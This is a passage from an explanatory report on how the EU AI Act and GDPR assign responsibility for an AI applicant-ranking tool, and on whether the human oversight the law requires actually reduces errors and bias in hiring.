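The last two rows differ only in what the maker wrote about the assistant. DLA Piper (2026) explains that the draft guidelines in effect presume that a broadly marketed general system has high-risk purposes unless its maker takes clear and coherent steps to exclude them in all the relevant documents. An exclusion in the terms of service may not be enough if the advertisements show a recruiter at work. This seems fair, because a company that profits from selling to recruiters should not be able to pass the legal duties to them in small print.

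When a customer becomes the provider, the original provider loses that role for the system but normally has to help. Since the 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider has no such duty if it "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The router firm would then have all the duties of a provider and, under this paragraph of the Act, no right to the information it needs to fulfil them. The exemption is understandable, since the maker never agreed to supply a hiring tool. The firm would do better to buy a tool meant for hiring.

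### How much fine-tuning makes a new model

A vendor that modifies a developer's model usually doesn't take over the developer's duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

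The European Commission notes that training computation is typically proportional to the number of the model's parameters, *N* (its weights), times the number of training examples, *D*. If the vendor adjusts all the weights, *N* cancels out:

$$\frac{C_{\text{fine-tuning}}}{C_{\text{original}}} \approx \frac{N\,D_{\text{fine-tuning}}}{N\,D_{\text{original}}} = \frac{D_{\text{fine-tuning}}}{D_{\text{original}}}$$

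Suppose the developer trained its model on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of words), and the vendor fine-tunes it once on a million applications of 1,000 tokens each, or a billion tokens in total. The vendor would need 5,000 times as many tokens to reach a third of the developer's total.

A vendor that neither knows nor can estimate the compute used to train the original model uses a fixed threshold instead: a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model is in the systemic-risk class, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. If the modification exceeds the applicable threshold, the vendor's documentation duties cover only the modification, but for a model with systemic risk the vendor must also assess and reduce that risk. The Commission admits that few modifications currently qualify.

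The amount of computation used to fine-tune a model is a poor guide to the harm it could do in hiring. A vendor could fine-tune a model on 10,000 past hiring decisions in an afternoon and teach it to copy the recruiters' prejudices. The computation test determines only who is responsible for the model. The vendor remains the provider of the ranking system however little computation it used, and is therefore responsible for prejudices in the tool, including any that came with the model.

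### Where responsibility can get lost

If the tool ranks people with long career breaks too low, the cause could be the developer's training text, the vendor's fine-tuning examples or the router firm's job description. The developer knows what it trained on, the vendor has the test results, and only the router firm can see whom it rejected. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. One company can fill several of these roles, as the vendor does here, or four companies can fill one each, with only part of the evidence available to each company.

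The Act makes the vendor responsible for gathering this evidence. The vendor must have a written agreement with its suppliers, including the model's developer, on the information and technical access it needs. The 2026 amendments introduced fines for breaking this rule. The arrangement works best when the vendor is a large customer that can negotiate its contract, because a start-up that accepts a developer's standard terms online has little say in them.

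A vendor that builds on an open model may have no contract with the model's developer. The Act exempts developers of most free and open-source models from the duty to document their models for companies that build on them. It does not exempt those developers from the rule on written agreements, but a vendor that downloads the weights from a public website may never have contacted the developer.

Updates cause another problem. If the developer replaces the model behind the tool, the tool may rank applicants differently, and the recruiter will have been trained on the old version. The vendor should notice this when it monitors the tool. It is less clear when such a change becomes a "substantial modification" that requires a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, points out that AI systems change frequently, and in June the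 Commission was still writing its guidelines on this subject. Schnurr, a researcher at CERRE, also wants clearer rules on changes of purpose.

The hardest case may be an ordinary one, in which a team leader on the support desk pastes twelve applications into the desk's assistant and asks for the best three. Nobody has bought a ranking tool, assigned an overseer or told the applicants. Under the Act, the router firm could become the provider of a high-risk system because of one request that its managers never heard about. It is doubtful whether a single prompt "modifies the intended purpose" of the assistant, but if it doesn't, the applicants may have no provider to hold responsible for the ranking.

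Supervision is also divided. The EU's AI Office generally supervises systems whose maker also made the underlying model or belongs to the same group of companies as the model's maker. National authorities supervise most other systems, as well as deployers outside that group. If one developer made both the assistant and its model, the AI Office would investigate that developer and a national authority would investigate the router firm over the same twelve applications.

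### What applies in December 2026

The amendments changed the timetable more than the content of the oversight rules:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices, and a duty to promote staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the Commission's power to enforce the developers' duties |
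| 2 August 2027 | Developers' duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14, 25 and 26 for the uses in Annex III, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices |

For now, the developer has duties that the European Commission can enforce, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, but the Act does not require the vendor or the router firm to arrange oversight of the ranking tool. Both must take steps to develop their staff's understanding of AI, but the amendments also weakened this duty. Companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

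The December 2027 date also has a large exception. If the vendor lawfully puts its tool on the market before then, the high-risk rules apply only once the vendor significantly changes the tool's design. The exception covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so the router firm could use an old tool without assigning anyone to oversee it. The vendor could also keep selling the unchanged tool to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exception gives vendors a reason to launch early and leave the design alone, even when a newer model would rank applicants more fairly.

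Legislators agreed to the delay because the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the official technical standards. Companies that follow these standards can presume that they comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management. The rest were still in development, so vendors have mainly the text of Article 14 and any guidance from national authorities to work out what counts as adequate oversight.

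### When a score counts as a decision

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already protects the applicants. Its Article 22, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

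Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a company can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "reject". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency told her the score and the general method, but withheld the weights of the different factors. It argued that it only produced scores and that its customers made the decisions.

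The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because only the lender would have made a decision, and it usually would not hold the information that the agency has. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

The judgment concerned credit, but its reasoning fits the ranking tool quite well. If the recruiter opens only the top 40 applications, the other 360 people are rejected on their scores alone, whatever the firm's policy on human review. SCHUFA, however, calculated scores for its own business. If a vendor ranks applicants purely on the router firm's instructions, the firm would normally remain responsible under the GDPR. A vendor that scores a shared pool of candidates for many employers would be more like SCHUFA.

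The firm might rely on the contract exception. The authorities accept in their guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automation to make a shortlist, but that argument is weak for a firm with 400.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act left Article 22 unchanged. A separate Commission proposal from November 2025 would reword it so that an automated decision can count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Under that wording, the router firm's 400 applications would be much less of an obstacle to claiming that automated decisions are necessary.

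*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports Cornelia Kutterer's suggestion that companies take cues from the GDPR when they plan oversight. The comparison is limited because meaningful human review can take a decision outside the GDPR's Article 22, whereas under the AI Act the same tool stays high-risk and must also have an overseer.

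Fines under the AI Act do not go to the applicant. To get compensation, she would have to bring a claim under the GDPR or discrimination law, normally against the employer. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only for injury and damage to property or data, so they would not compensate her for not getting the job.

### Whether the assigned person can oversee

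All these rules assume that a trained person with authority will notice when the machine is wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about process plants and cockpits. She observed that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, then expect those people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Even a motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. The skills operators need in an emergency also fade from disuse. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

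Some simple arithmetic supports her. Let *e* be the share of applicants the tool misjudges, *c* the share of those mistakes that the recruiter corrects, and *w* the share of correct judgements that she wrongly overturns. After her review, the share of mistakes is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)\,w$$

so her review reduces mistakes only if

$$\frac{c}{w} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

The next table assumes that she corrects half of the tool's mistakes and overturns 5% of its correct judgements:

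| Tool's mistakes in 400 applications | Mistakes after her review |
|---|---|
| 80 (20%) | 56 |
| 40 (10%) | 38 |
| 20 (5%) | 29 |
| 8 (2%) | 24 |

A legal duty to have a person review a tool's output does not guarantee fewer mistakes. The same recruiter who reduces the errors of a poor tool can add errors to a good one. To improve on a tool that errs in 5% of cases, she would have to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong judgement as a right one. Hiring decisions are rarely so clearly right or wrong, though, and an applicant may value having a person read the application for its own sake.

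Ben Green made a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do things the evidence suggests they can't, such as judging the quality of an algorithm's advice. Oversight can then make matters worse by making a faulty system look acceptable and shifting the blame to the overseer. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the law would put the overseer in that position.

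Recent experiments on hiring mostly support Green. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals followed a discriminatory system as often as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between applicants with advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the advice strongly favoured one race, they followed it up to 90% of the time.

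The first study is harder to dismiss than the second because its participants worked in personnel and banking, the fields they were judging. The second used online participants who, like Anthropic's 1,053 testers, had no stake in the result. Neither study tested an employer that had carefully set up everything the AI Act will require, so neither shows that such an arrangement would fail.

### Training, authority and checks on outcomes

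Defenders of oversight can reply that the people in these studies lacked the conditions for overseeing well. Sterz, Baum and colleagues name four in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024): the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The AI Act covers the power to change what happens fairly well, through the override and the stop function, and partly covers access to the facts. A recruiter's self-control depends on how tired she is, and her intentions depend on what her employer rewards, so these are largely up to the router firm.

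Training is the usual remedy and probably helps a little. In the study by Wilson and colleagues, participants who first took a test of their own unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit racial stereotypes. This effect was small compared with the influence of the biased advice. Training on the particular tool, with examples of its mistakes, might help more, and Article 14 gives the router firm a basis for demanding such examples from the vendor.

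Authority to refuse is more promising because the employer controls it directly. The firm could let recruiters override the tool without giving a reason, and leave overrides out of their performance reviews. It could also let them stop using the tool for a vacancy. Some recruiters would then override it wrongly, and the arithmetic above shows that this can be costly. The firm can find out whether overrides help only by following up on some of them.

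Green would put the burden on institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would be able to review the case. The vendor's assessment under the AI Act could include such evidence, but it's unclear how much a regulator would demand. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) points out that nobody has a clear standard for when oversight is "effective". A checklist would take little work but might prove little. A better test would be to plant wrong rankings among the real ones, as Anthropic did with commands, though the vendor would have to repeat it for different workplaces.

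Checks on outcomes avoid much of the problem with attention, and they can reveal patterns that no review of single cases could. If 200 women and 200 men apply to the router firm and the tool shortlists 12 of the women and 28 of the men, each rejection might look reasonable on its own, and a careful recruiter could approve all 360 without noticing the gap. Yet chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. The gap doesn't prove discrimination, since the men may have had more relevant experience, but the firm would know where to look. The firm could also have somebody read 40 randomly chosen rejected applications without seeing the scores, which would take less than a day at ten minutes each.

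Such checks come too late to help an applicant unless the firm makes them before sending rejections. They work badly for small employers with few applicants and for irreversible actions like deleting a database. When a firm has many applicants, though, they seem a better use of a recruiter's time than approving hundreds of scores one by one.

The 2026 amendments make checks for bias somewhat easier. A new Article 4a allows but does not require deployers to process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. Article 26 requires the router firm to monitor the tool on the basis of the vendor's instructions, so the firm would have to compare its shortlist with its applicants only if the vendor had told it to.
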